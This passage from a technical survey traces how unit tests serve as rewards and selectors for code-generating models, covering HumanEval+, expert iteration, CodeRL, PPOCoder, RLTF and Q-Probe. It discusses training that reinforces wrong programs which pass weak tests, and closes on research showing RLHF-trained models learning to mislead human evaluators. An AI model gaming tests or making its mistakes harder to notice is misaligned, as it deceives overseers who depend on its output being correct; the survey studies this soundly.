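The ranking of the models also changed. On the original tests, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, solved 73.2% and 71.3% of the problems, no better than ChatGPT's 73.2%. On HumanEval+ they solved 64.6% and 67.1%, and ChatGPT solved 63.4%. Each of the 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so WizardCoder's lead is only two problems, too few to show that it is the better model. Phind leads by six, after trailing by three on the original tests. A safer conclusion is that strengthening weak tests doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount, so weak tests can mislead about which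 model is better as well as about how good the models are.

Expected outputs produced by the reference solutions are reliable only if those solutions are correct. Liu's team rewrote all 164 and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One date-checking function rejected 31 December 1999 because its programmer had left out a pair of brackets, yet it had passed all of HumanEval's own tests for that problem. If EvalPlus had used the function unchanged, every model that handled the date correctly would have failed the extra tests.

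The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues tried to shrink HumanEval+ while keeping its power to catch errors. They first selected tests that together run every branch of the reference solution, a common standard in software testing. GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on these tests, close to its 88.4% on the original HumanEval. Selecting tests that detect small bugs planted in the reference solution lowered the score to 82.9%. The most effective method was to select tests that had caught wrong programs by *other* language models, which lowered it to 78.7% with about 14 tests per problem. Combining all three methods gave 78.0% with 16 tests, compared with 76.2% for the full set of 764. Different models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so a few tests that target those mistakes can be nearly as effective as hundreds of others.

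## 2022 and 2023: the same tests become a training reward

In 2021, researchers fine-tuned models on APPS and MBPP to imitate human solutions, raising the probability the model gave to each solution. The training problems also came with tests, so researchers could instead run the model's own programs and train on the test results. By 2023 they were doing this both by fine-tuning on the programs that passed and by using the test score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

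### What imitation leaves out

Imitation raises log π(a\*), where a\* is the reference solution, and this can conflict with raising the expected return. Program probabilities add up to 1, so making the reference more likely lowers the total probability of all other programs, including correct ones that solve the problem another way. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, call the existence of many valid programs for one specification *program aliasing*. They also point to *exposure bias*. During imitation the model always continues a correct human prefix, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

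The experiments used Karel, a small teaching language for moving an agent around a grid. The model saw five pairs of grids, before and after, and had to write a program that also worked on a sixth pair. After learning to imitate a million examples, its top-ranked program worked on 71.91% of the test tasks and matched the reference program exactly on 39.94%. Further training rewarded programs that worked on all six pairs. The best variant, which also favored programs that finished quickly, reached 77.12%, while exact matches fell to 32.17%.

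The simplest form of reinforcement learning lowered the score to 68.39%. A model already trained by imitation tends to produce the same few programs when sampled, so the better variants scored a list of distinct, likely programs instead. Even the best variant did slightly worse than imitation alone when the model could generate fifty programs per task, producing a working one for 85.38% of tasks compared with 86.37%.

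### Expert iteration

The simplest way to use the test results is to sample many programs for each training prompt, discard the ones that fail, fine-tune on the rest, and repeat with the improved model. Researchers call this *expert iteration*. *CodeIt* (2024) traces the name to a 2017 paper by Anthony and colleagues and describes two alternating stages: a search for better outputs than the model usually produces, and training the model to imitate them. In games, searching through possible moves often took a lot of computation, but for code it is enough to sample programs and run the tests.

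With an all-or-nothing reward, and if fine-tuning reproduces the kept programs exactly, one round changes the policy on a prompt to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,r(a)}{J}$$

In the median example, this round of training left the wrong program A and the correct program B in the ratio 5 to 3.

Versions of the idea predate its use on large models. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) trained a model on randomly generated programs, replaced them with the model's own predictions wherever those passed all the examples and some held-out cases, then retrained the model. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), models wrote both programming puzzles and their solutions, which a computer could check. Fine-tuning on the pairs that passed this check more than doubled the models' accuracy on test puzzles.

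Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on their own passing programs for the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS. They sampled 64 programs per problem and kept at most 10 that passed, so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Each round fine-tuned the original model rather than the latest one. This gave similar results on APPS and much better results on HumanEval, which they had not trained on. The share of APPS test problems solved rose by 5.6 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.4 for the largest.

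Nearly all of this came from the first round. In the second, the score on the training problems kept rising while the scores on held-out APPS problems and on HumanEval fell. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems, which seems right. Weak tests alone would not explain the drop on APPS. The held-out problems have the same kind of tests, so a model that had learned to write wrong programs that pass would have scored higher on both the training and held-out problems.

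Fine-tuning on the model's own programs also beat fine-tuning on human solutions by a wide margin, partly because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem. But in a parallel experiment on mathematics, with one solution per question from each source, the model's own solutions still worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write.

### The policy gradient

Expert iteration throws failures away, and it collects a whole dataset before each change to the model. The *policy gradient* uses every scored program, including failures, and can update the model after each small batch. It estimates the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises expected return fastest. For a single prompt,

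$$\nabla J=\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The result is an average over programs the model writes, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The tests only have to return a number, and the method doesn't require knowing how a change to the program would change that number.

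Subtracting a constant b, called a *baseline*, from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The gradient therefore also equals the average of (r(a) − b) ∇log π(a). A common choice for b is the expected return J, which makes programs that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

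To apply this to the median task, give each of the three programs its own adjustable number θ, called a *logit*, and let π(a) be proportional to exp(θₐ), which is known as a *softmax* policy. The derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ_c is then 1 − π(c) if a is c, and −π(c) otherwise. Putting this into the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_c}=\pi(c)\,\big(r(c)-J\big)$$

With J = 0.8, the three logits move in these proportions:

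| Program | π | r − J | Change in logit | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: middle element after sorting | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 | No |
| B: true median | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 | Yes |
| C: first element | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | No |

The example also shows how a baseline reduces variance. When the change to A's logit is estimated from one sampled program, the estimate averages +0.10 with or without a baseline. Without one, the estimate is +0.5 when the sample is A, −0.5 when it is B and 0 when it is C, so its variance is 0.19. A baseline of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.03.

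The probability of A, the wrong program that passes the tests, rises fastest. A and B earn the same reward, so A's only advantage is that the model already writes it more often, and each step increases that advantage. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, B's probability rises a little from 0.30 and then falls. When the expected return reaches 0.99, A is at about 0.78 and B at 0.21. At an expected return of 0.999, B is just under 0.10. Expert iteration on the same two tests would have left B at 0.375.

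If the model had started with B at 0.5 and A at 0.3, the same process would have favored B, the correct program. The policy gradient amplifies whichever passing program the model already prefers, so a false positive does the most damage when it is a mistake the model often makes. A test suite that catches many rare errors can still reinforce a common one that it misses. The exact numbers apply only to the toy example, because real models don't have a separate logit for each program. The same parameters produce every program, so reinforcing A might also make B more likely. But no method can separate A from B using a reward that is the same for both.

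### CodeRL: four outcomes and a critic

A program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The plain policy gradient therefore penalizes every token of a failed program by the same factor, including tokens in correct lines. Much of the design work in 2022 and 2023 went into this problem and a related one: most attempts at a hard programming task fail and so earn the same score.

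Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, started from CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters (Codex had 12 billion), and scored its programs on four levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1 |

The baseline was the reward of the program the model writes when it always takes the most likely next token. If that program crashes and a sampled one runs but gives a wrong answer, the sampled program's reward minus the baseline is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes the sampled program more likely. The model can therefore learn from problems it can't yet solve.

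To spread the credit over tokens, CodeRL trained a second model, the *critic*, to read a problem and a program and predict which of the four outcomes would follow. The update then became

$$\nabla J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(a)-r(a_{\text{greedy}})\big)\sum_t \hat q_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid a_{<t},x)\Big]$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the probability that the critic gives, at token t, to the outcome that actually occurred. Tokens at which the critic can already recognise the result count for more. The critic learns these weights from verdicts on whole programs, so nothing guarantees that they mark the tokens that caused a failure. The sampled programs came from a fixed collection, which makes this an offline method, and half of the training steps remained ordinary imitation, to keep the model from drifting.

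On APPS, adding reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 2.00% to 2.20%, or 10 more of the 5,000 test problems. The paper's headline score of 2.69% also includes *critic sampling*, which runs the model's programs on example tests at test time and then refines or repairs them. Le and colleagues also tried the APPS-trained model on MBPP without further training. There, pass@80 rose from 60.2% to 63.0%, compared with 61.4% for a 137-billion-parameter Google model trained on MBPP itself. With 80 attempts per problem and only three tests, all visible in the prompt, wrong programs have many chances to pass.

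### PPOCoder: bringing resemblance back

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept CodeRL's four levels and replaced its update rule with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO takes several small steps on each batch of samples but limits how far they can go. If $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $\hat A$ is an estimate of how much better than expected the result was, PPO maximises the average of

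$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

PPOCoder sets ε = 0.2, so making a successful token more than 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update does not improve the training objective further. PPOCoder also subtracts a *KL penalty*, β log(π/π_start), which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Shojaee and colleagues preferred this to CodeRL's method of mixing imitation into training, which they thought encouraged memorisation.

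They also added two scores for resemblance to the reference solution: the share of its syntactic structures that the program reproduces, and the share of its data-flow links. They wanted a less sparse reward, but rewarding resemblance brings back the problem of program aliasing. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and has the same weight as the test verdict, so a program that fails a test earns a higher reward than a program that passes every test if the sum of its two resemblance scores is more than 1.3 higher.

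On APPS, the paper reports a pass@1 of 1.74% for PPOCoder and 1.71% for CodeRL, a difference of fewer than two problems in 5,000. The training had a much larger effect on whether code compiled. In a task with no unit tests, the model completed the last 25 tokens of a Python function and was rewarded for compiling and for resembling the original code. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original ending went from 42.61% to 42.63%.

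Experiments on MBPP, again with models trained on APPS, measured the effect of adding each part of the reward. CodeT5 without reinforcement learning had a pass@1 of 3.4%, and only 50.1% of its programs compiled. The four-level reward alone raised pass@1 to 16.4% and the share that compiled to 71.2%. Adding the resemblance scores raised them to 26.1% and 96.5%. A model whose programs are invalid half the time can improve a lot just by learning to write valid Python, so these gains are weaker evidence of better problem-solving than they seem. They do suggest that resemblance, though a flawed measure, helped a weak model find programs that ran.

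### RLTF: fresh samples and finer feedback

CodeRL learned from programs that an earlier version of the model had written. In the Tencent paper *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes little sense for code, where new test results are easy to get. In their online setup, one machine trained the model while three others kept writing and testing programs with recent versions of it. Training drew on the latest 6,400 programs, refreshed every 50 steps. At first, a generated program that crashed with a segmentation fault could hang the whole process, so the team switched to running each program separately.

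RLTF keeps CodeRL's levels and adds two kinds of feedback. One uses the error message. If a program fails because of, say, an undefined name, the penalty falls only on the line that the message points to, whereas a timeout or runaway recursion counts against the whole program. (The line that crashes isn't always the line with the mistake.) The other gives partial credit:

$$r=-0.3+1.3\times\frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}$$

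A program that passes 8 of 10 tests gets 0.74. The baseline for both this score and the four-level reward is the best program the model has written so far for that problem, so training reinforces a new program only if it scores higher.

The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues add or remove one part at a time, give these results on the 5,000 APPS test problems:

| Training of CodeT5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
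|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.30% | 3.39% | 17.80% |
| + four-level reward, online | 1.37% | 3.50% | 18.31% |
| + penalties on error lines | 1.41% | 3.67% | 19.32% |
| + share of tests passed | 1.45% | 3.78% | 19.92% |

Every addition helps, but the last two add 0.04 points each to pass@1, or two problems in 5,000, and chance differences between training runs could easily be that large. The consistent rise across all three columns is better evidence that the additions help than any single step. The finer feedback added 0.05 points with offline samples and 0.08 with online ones. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.2 to 1.0 increased pass@1 from 1.34% to 1.45%, a larger gain than from both kinds of finer feedback combined, presumably because more varied programs provide more information about what passes. With a larger base model, CodeGen 2.7B, the full method raised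 pass@1 from 1.64% to 2.04%.

The trained CodeGen model wrote fewer programs that crashed or didn't compile, and more that passed the tests. But it also wrote more that ran but gave wrong answers, because fixing a crash often exposes a mistake in the logic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method is better at removing runtime and compiler errors than logic errors.

### How much of this held up

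The papers disagree about how well the same methods score. These are their pass@1 figures on APPS for CodeT5 at 770 million parameters, without critic sampling:

| | In the CodeRL paper | In the PPOCoder paper | In the RLTF paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 2.00% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| CodeRL | 2.20% | 1.71% | 1.30% |
| PPOCoder | | 1.74% | 1.32% |
| RLTF | | | 1.45% |

Liu and colleagues ran the released CodeRL model and got a lower pass@1 than its paper reports, no better than imitation alone. PPOCoder's APPS code and models were not public, so they scaled its published score down by the same proportion, which makes the 1.32% an estimate. On MBPP, PPOCoder led CodeRL in pass@80 by 5.2 points in its own paper but by only 0.1 in Liu and colleagues' paper (68.2% against 68.1%). The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because CodeRL's score differs between papers by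 more than any of the methods improves on imitation within a single paper.

These scores also don't measure how much of the improvement came from correct programs. Earlier checks had found that most passing programs in some APPS samples were wrong, and these models still solved only one or two problems in a hundred. A policy trained and evaluated on APPS tests can raise its score by making mistakes that both the training and evaluation tests miss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may lack variety and that programs that pass them may not be correct.

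The experiments did establish that a language model can train on test verdicts without collapsing, provided it starts from imitation and something holds it near its starting point. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner test of whether the verdicts add anything to imitation. They wrote 100 short Python functions by hand, chained them into thousands of longer ones, and held out problems built from a separate group of the short functions. After imitation training, reinforcement learning on the same prompts still greatly improved the model's results on the held-out problems. Their model was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were artificial.

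Their reward was much simpler than earlier ones. It was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty. They kept PPO and dropped the error levels, the resemblance scores and the line-by-line blame. The reward in *RLEF*, from the same year, is nearly as simple, with only a small extra penalty for invalid code. Once a model reliably writes programs that run, the finer error levels add little. RLTF's partial credit has remained an option for longer, though the 2026 comparison of pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards found little benefit from it by the end of training. Later work also kept online sampling and baselines. GRPO, a method common in later large training runs, uses the average score of a group of samples as its baseline, which takes less compute.

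Expert iteration remains in use alongside these methods. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to models that revise their code over several attempts, using a learned scoring model to choose which programs to imitate. *AuXSpec* (2026) ran three rounds of it with a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of programs and repairs them when they fail a check. Of the 2,268 successful runs it kept from one set of problems, 685 had succeeded at the first attempt, so the model learned mostly from its own corrections.

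## 2024: learning to choose among samples from test verdicts

CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF all changed the model that writes the programs. The pass@k results suggest an approach that takes less compute, which is learning to choose among the model's samples. When Codex wrote a hundred samples per problem, at least one often passed, but nobody could reliably pick it out without the tests. *Q-Probe*, the 2024 paper in which Li and colleagues set out the oracle-reward setting, uses test verdicts on training problems to learn how to choose. The language model stays frozen, and the system runs no tests when it answers a new prompt.

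### A linear score and a random choice

Each layer of a language model represents every token it reads as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state* or *embedding*. A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from these numbers. The probe here is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding φ(x, a) of a prompt x and a finished program a by a weight, then adds the results to get a score, Q(x, a). It has about 4,096 weights and trains in a few seconds, whereas even efficient fine-tuning of the language model took several hours.

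To answer a prompt, the system samples k programs from the frozen model, p₀, and scores each one. It then draws one of them at random, choosing program i with probability

$$\frac{\exp(Q(x,a_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(Q(x,a_j)/\beta)}$$

The temperature β controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. If three programs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.1% with β = 0.1, but 42%, 38% and 21% with β = 1. The method saves resources in training but uses more afterward, since every answer requires generating k programs instead of one.

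### What the choice converges to

Li and colleagues prove that as k grows, this policy approaches

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{p_0(a\mid x)\,\exp(Q(x,a)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p_0}\big[\exp(Q(x,b)/\beta)\big]$$

Given k samples, the probability of returning a particular program a is the share of samples that are a, times exp(Q(x, a)/β), divided by the average of exp(Q/β) over the samples. As k grows, the share tends to p₀(a|x) and the average tends to Z by the law of large numbers. Since the probability can't exceed 1, its expected value converges too.

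This limit is also the best possible compromise between scoring well and staying close to the original model. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, on which the KL penalties in the previous section were based:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often writes programs that p₀ hardly ever writes. In the median task, removing program C makes A and B each 1.25 times as likely, so the divergence is log 1.25, or about 0.22.

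The limiting policy maximises the expected score minus β times this divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof, with 1/β in place of β. Rearranging the definition of π\* gives Q = β log(π\*/p₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(x,a)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

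Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

The theorem concerns the probe's score, not the reward, and it holds however bad the probe is. Even a perfect probe would reproduce the tests' errors. If it gave A, B and C in the median task their exact rewards of 1, 1 and 0, then with β = 0.1 the limit would be 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B and almost 0 for C. The wrong program, A, would still be ahead, as it was after one round of expert iteration, which gave the same result.

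The real system can also perform far worse than the limit. Suppose 1% of the model's programs for a problem pass, and the probe again matches the rewards exactly. With β = 0.1, the limiting policy returns a passing program 99.6% of the time. But 48 samples contain no passing program 62% of the time, so the real system can succeed at most 38% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same sampling rule and proves that its divergence from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is sinh²(1/(2β))/k, which is about 115 at β = 0.1 and k = 48, too large to be useful.

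### Three ways to train the probe

The training data consists of programs sampled from the frozen model, each labelled 1 or 0 by the tests. Li and colleagues compare three *loss functions*, the quantities that training tries to make small. One is the squared error between score and reward:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x,a)-r(x,a))^2\big]$$

Another is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. It converts the score into a probability of passing, σ(Q), and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

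$$L_{CE}=-\mathbb{E}\big[r\log\sigma(Q)+(1-r)\log(1-\sigma(Q))\big]$$

Both train the probe to predict whether a single program passes. The policy-gradient loss instead takes several programs for the same prompt and looks at the choice among them:

$$L_{PG}=-\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,a_1)-b)\,\frac{\exp(Q(x,a_1)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(Q(x,a_j)/\beta)}\right]$$

Here b is the average reward in the training data. The loss is *importance-weighted*: the samples come from p₀, but the aim is a high average reward under the new policy, so each reward needs a weight of π(a)/p₀(a). The softmax fraction supplies that weight, up to a constant factor of k. A lemma in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that this is exact on average for every k, although Li and colleagues present it as an approximation that becomes exact as k grows. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the expected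 return of the selection procedure for the number of samples used in training. The experiments trained with 10 samples per prompt, but the finished system chose among 48.

The policy-gradient loss also doesn't train the probe to judge how hard a prompt is. Adding the same number to the scores of all programs for one prompt multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the choice and the loss stay the same. The other two losses do change, and they train the probe to get that number right.

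Suppose half the training prompts are easy, with 90% of programs passing, and half are hard, with 10% passing. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every program on an easy prompt and 0.1 for every program on a hard one cuts this error by 64%, to 0.09, but it can't help choose among a prompt's programs because it gives them all the same score. A linear probe has little capacity, and training it with these two losses tends to use much of that capacity for recognising hard prompts.

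The trained probes' scores are consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues averaged each probe's scores over 200 programs per training prompt and compared the averages with the prompts' pass rates. The averages from the squared-error and cross-entropy probes followed the pass rates more closely than those from the policy-gradient probe.

Later experiments confirm that difficulty is easy to read from a model's hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict success from the prompt alone. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found that this helps little with choosing among programs for the same problem. They used AUROC, the probability that a passing program gets a higher score than a failing one, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen3-Coder-30B,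 a probe that read only the prompt scored 0.891 when the two programs could come from different problems, but 0.514 when both were written for the same problem.

### Results on MBPP and HumanEval

The main experiment used Code-LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023 already trained on code. The probe read its 26th layer. Training used the 464 MBPP prompts, and the final evaluation used 500 other MBPP prompts. The final evaluation also included the 164 HumanEval problems to test transfer. The system chose among 48 programs with β = 0.1, and the probe results are averages over ten training runs.

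| Method | MBPP test | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on passing programs | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Model prompted to judge its own 48 programs | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned reward model choosing among 48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Probe, squared error | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Probe, cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
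| Probe, policy gradient | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Policy-gradient probe with five examples | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| True tests choosing among 48 (pass@48) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

In their introduction, Li and colleagues report 17% higher accuracy on MBPP, meaning a rise of 17 percentage points from 0.29 to 0.46. But 0.29 is the score of a single program sampled at temperature 0.8. Someone who wants one program from this model would use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token and scores 0.38. The probe beats greedy decoding by 8 points and fine-tuning by 4, but it needs 48 sampled programs where each of those methods generates one. The squared-error probe only matches greedy decoding, despite the extra samples.

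The comparison omits the obvious baseline of choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. For Codex-S, this method captured about a sixth of the possible gain without any training on test verdicts. Li and colleagues chose not to assume access to the token probabilities it requires.

With five examples, the probe raised the score from 0.42 to 0.52. This result is more impressive because it shows that the probe adds something good prompting doesn't. Training the probe also takes little data. With verdicts on only 50 training prompts, the policy-gradient probe scored about 0.40. The fine-tuned reward model did worse than any of the probes despite having far more adjustable parameters, perhaps because it overfitted to 464 prompts.

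### When more samples make things worse

The policy-gradient probe kept improving as k rose, though the gains were levelling off by 48. The squared-error and cross-entropy probes got slightly worse.

This can happen because a larger pool, though more likely to contain a correct program, is also more likely to contain a wrong one with an undeservedly high score. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are wrong but score above every correct one. A pool of 48 samples then contains at least one such program 38% of the time, and whenever it does, a selector that takes the top score returns a wrong program.

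The same thing can happen with much larger selectors. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge the work of *coding agents*, systems that explore a software project, run commands and edit files. Selectors trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled attempts could do worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. The researchers attribute the decline to attempts unlike any in the training data, which appear more often in larger pools and which selectors can mistakenly score highly.

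### The gap between the probe and the tests

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term *generation-verification gap* for pass@k minus the selector's success rate. For the best probe on MBPP, the gap is 0.76 − 0.46 = 0.30, which means that on 30% of the problems, Code-LLaMA wrote a program that passes the tests but the system returned one that doesn't.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs from gpt-3.5-turbo, a stronger model available only through OpenAI's interface, which did not expose the model's hidden states. They therefore fed the programs to an open model, CodeLlama-70b-Python, and applied the probe to its hidden states. The table reports the best of the three probes in each case, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

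| Programs from | Benchmark | Greedy | Best probe | True tests | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-LLaMA-7B | MBPP | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 21% |
| Code-LLaMA-7B | HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MBPP | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 27% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 23% |

The MBPP gain for gpt-3.5-turbo, from 0.65 to 0.69, is much smaller than the 17-point headline gain. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a stronger model leaves less room for improvement and because another model's embeddings are less informative. But the probe captured at least as large a share of the possible gain over greedy decoding as it did for Code-LLaMA, so the smaller room for improvement may explain most of the difference.

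The policy-gradient loss had no advantage with gpt-3.5-turbo. It tied with cross-entropy on MBPP, and on HumanEval it scored 0.58, below greedy decoding, while cross-entropy scored 0.64. The choice of embedding also affected the results. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, which is probably built for search, the linear probes gained at most a point on MBPP and nothing on HumanEval. Three-layer probes on those embeddings did better on MBPP, at up to 0.68, but did worse than a single random sample on HumanEval, which suggests they had overfitted to the MBPP problems.

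Only part of the 0.30 gap comes from correct programs that were not selected. With 48 attempts per problem, pass@48 likely counts some problems for which only wrong programs passed the tests. The probe's 0.46 also includes some wrong programs, but probably fewer, because the system can submit only one program per problem.

### Later selectors

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter selector on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the difficulty of the problem cancels out, as it does with the policy-gradient probe. When choosing among eight programs, the selector did about as well as CURE, a system in which the model writes its own tests and keeps the program that passes most of them, and it took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of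 CURE's 3.20. On records from a training run, the selector's top choice was correct 79.8% of the time, but its training pairs came from the same kind of run, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar problems. *CodeScaler* also uses the selector as a training reward.

Training by comparing programs within a problem does not always work better. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a linear scorer that reads every layer at every token. In their tests, mostly on mathematics and reasoning, cross-entropy worked better on average than two alternatives. They had 6,000 training problems per dataset, and more data may help a probe learn both which problems are hard and which answers are good.

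When the programming language changes, predictors have more persistent trouble telling passing programs from failing ones for the same problem. Campos and colleagues trained several kinds of predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on another of the three. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across problems, but only 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. One method that learns from the difference between a passing and a failing program for the same problem did no better, so a comparative training signal doesn't seem to be enough. They recommend using such predictors for "triage rather than selection", which means deciding which problems need checking, not which program to keep.

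Selectors have produced larger gains for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for agents, has 500 reported issues from real software projects and grades each fix with hidden tests. Shum and colleagues raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts at each issue. But selectors still choose less well than the hidden tests would. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model chose among three fixes per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone and 84.4% for a perfect selector.

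Machine-written tests can help close the gap, but they have flaws. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that such tests often fail to separate good candidates from bad, and that for a few problems, up to 10% of the tests pass wrong fixes and fail correct ones. Learned selectors can rely on superficial cues. Some systems therefore use a learned selector to narrow down the candidates, run tests on those that remain, and use the selector again to choose among those that do best on the tests.

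*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the initial narrowing in such a system with a filter similar to the 2024 probe. The filter combines a linear score of the agent's hidden states with their distance from the states of past successes and failures, and it keeps the better half of 16 candidates. This cut the tokens used for verification by 49% to 62% across three agents. The agent DeepSWE-Preview solved 60.06% of issues with the filter and 59.26% with the original system, a difference of about four issues. When at least one of the 16 candidates was correct, the filter kept a correct one 97.7% of the time. Keeping eight candidates at random would have done so 93.2% of the time, so most of the filter's apparent accuracy comes from keeping half the candidates.

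## 2024 and 2025: tests as the yardstick for weaker supervision

Much of the work people want from language models has no tests. Nobody can check a business plan or a literature review against known answers, so developers train on weaker signals, such as whether a person approves of the output. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. It can do this by getting better at the task or by making its mistakes harder to notice, and developers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

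In programming, researchers can check whether training on a weaker signal, such as approval, improves a model. They withhold the tests during training, then run them on the finished policy. If the pass rate rises along with approval, the model has probably become better at the task, but if only approval rises, it has just become more convincing.

### Three rewards for one program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, carried out this experiment on APPS. They distinguish three rewards:

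| Reward | What it represents | Value on APPS |
|---|---|---|
| R\*, the oracle reward | What the developer really wants | 1 if the program passes every test (34 per problem on average, by their count) |
| R^human, the human reward | The verdict of a person with limited time | 1 if an evaluator with ten minutes is more than 50% confident that the program is correct |
| R^train, the training reward | A cheap automatic substitute for that verdict | 1 if the program passes the problem's two simplest tests |

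R^train would normally be a model trained on human ratings, but the team had too few ratings of programs to train one. In a pilot study, their evaluators often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The team imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests for each problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63). R\* had a correlation of 0.49 with those verdicts, so the two easy tests predicted a person's verdict better than the full set did.

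The programming half of the study used reinforcement learning on a very weak test suite. People judged the resulting programs only after training, to see whether the programs would fool them.

### More approval, hardly more correctness

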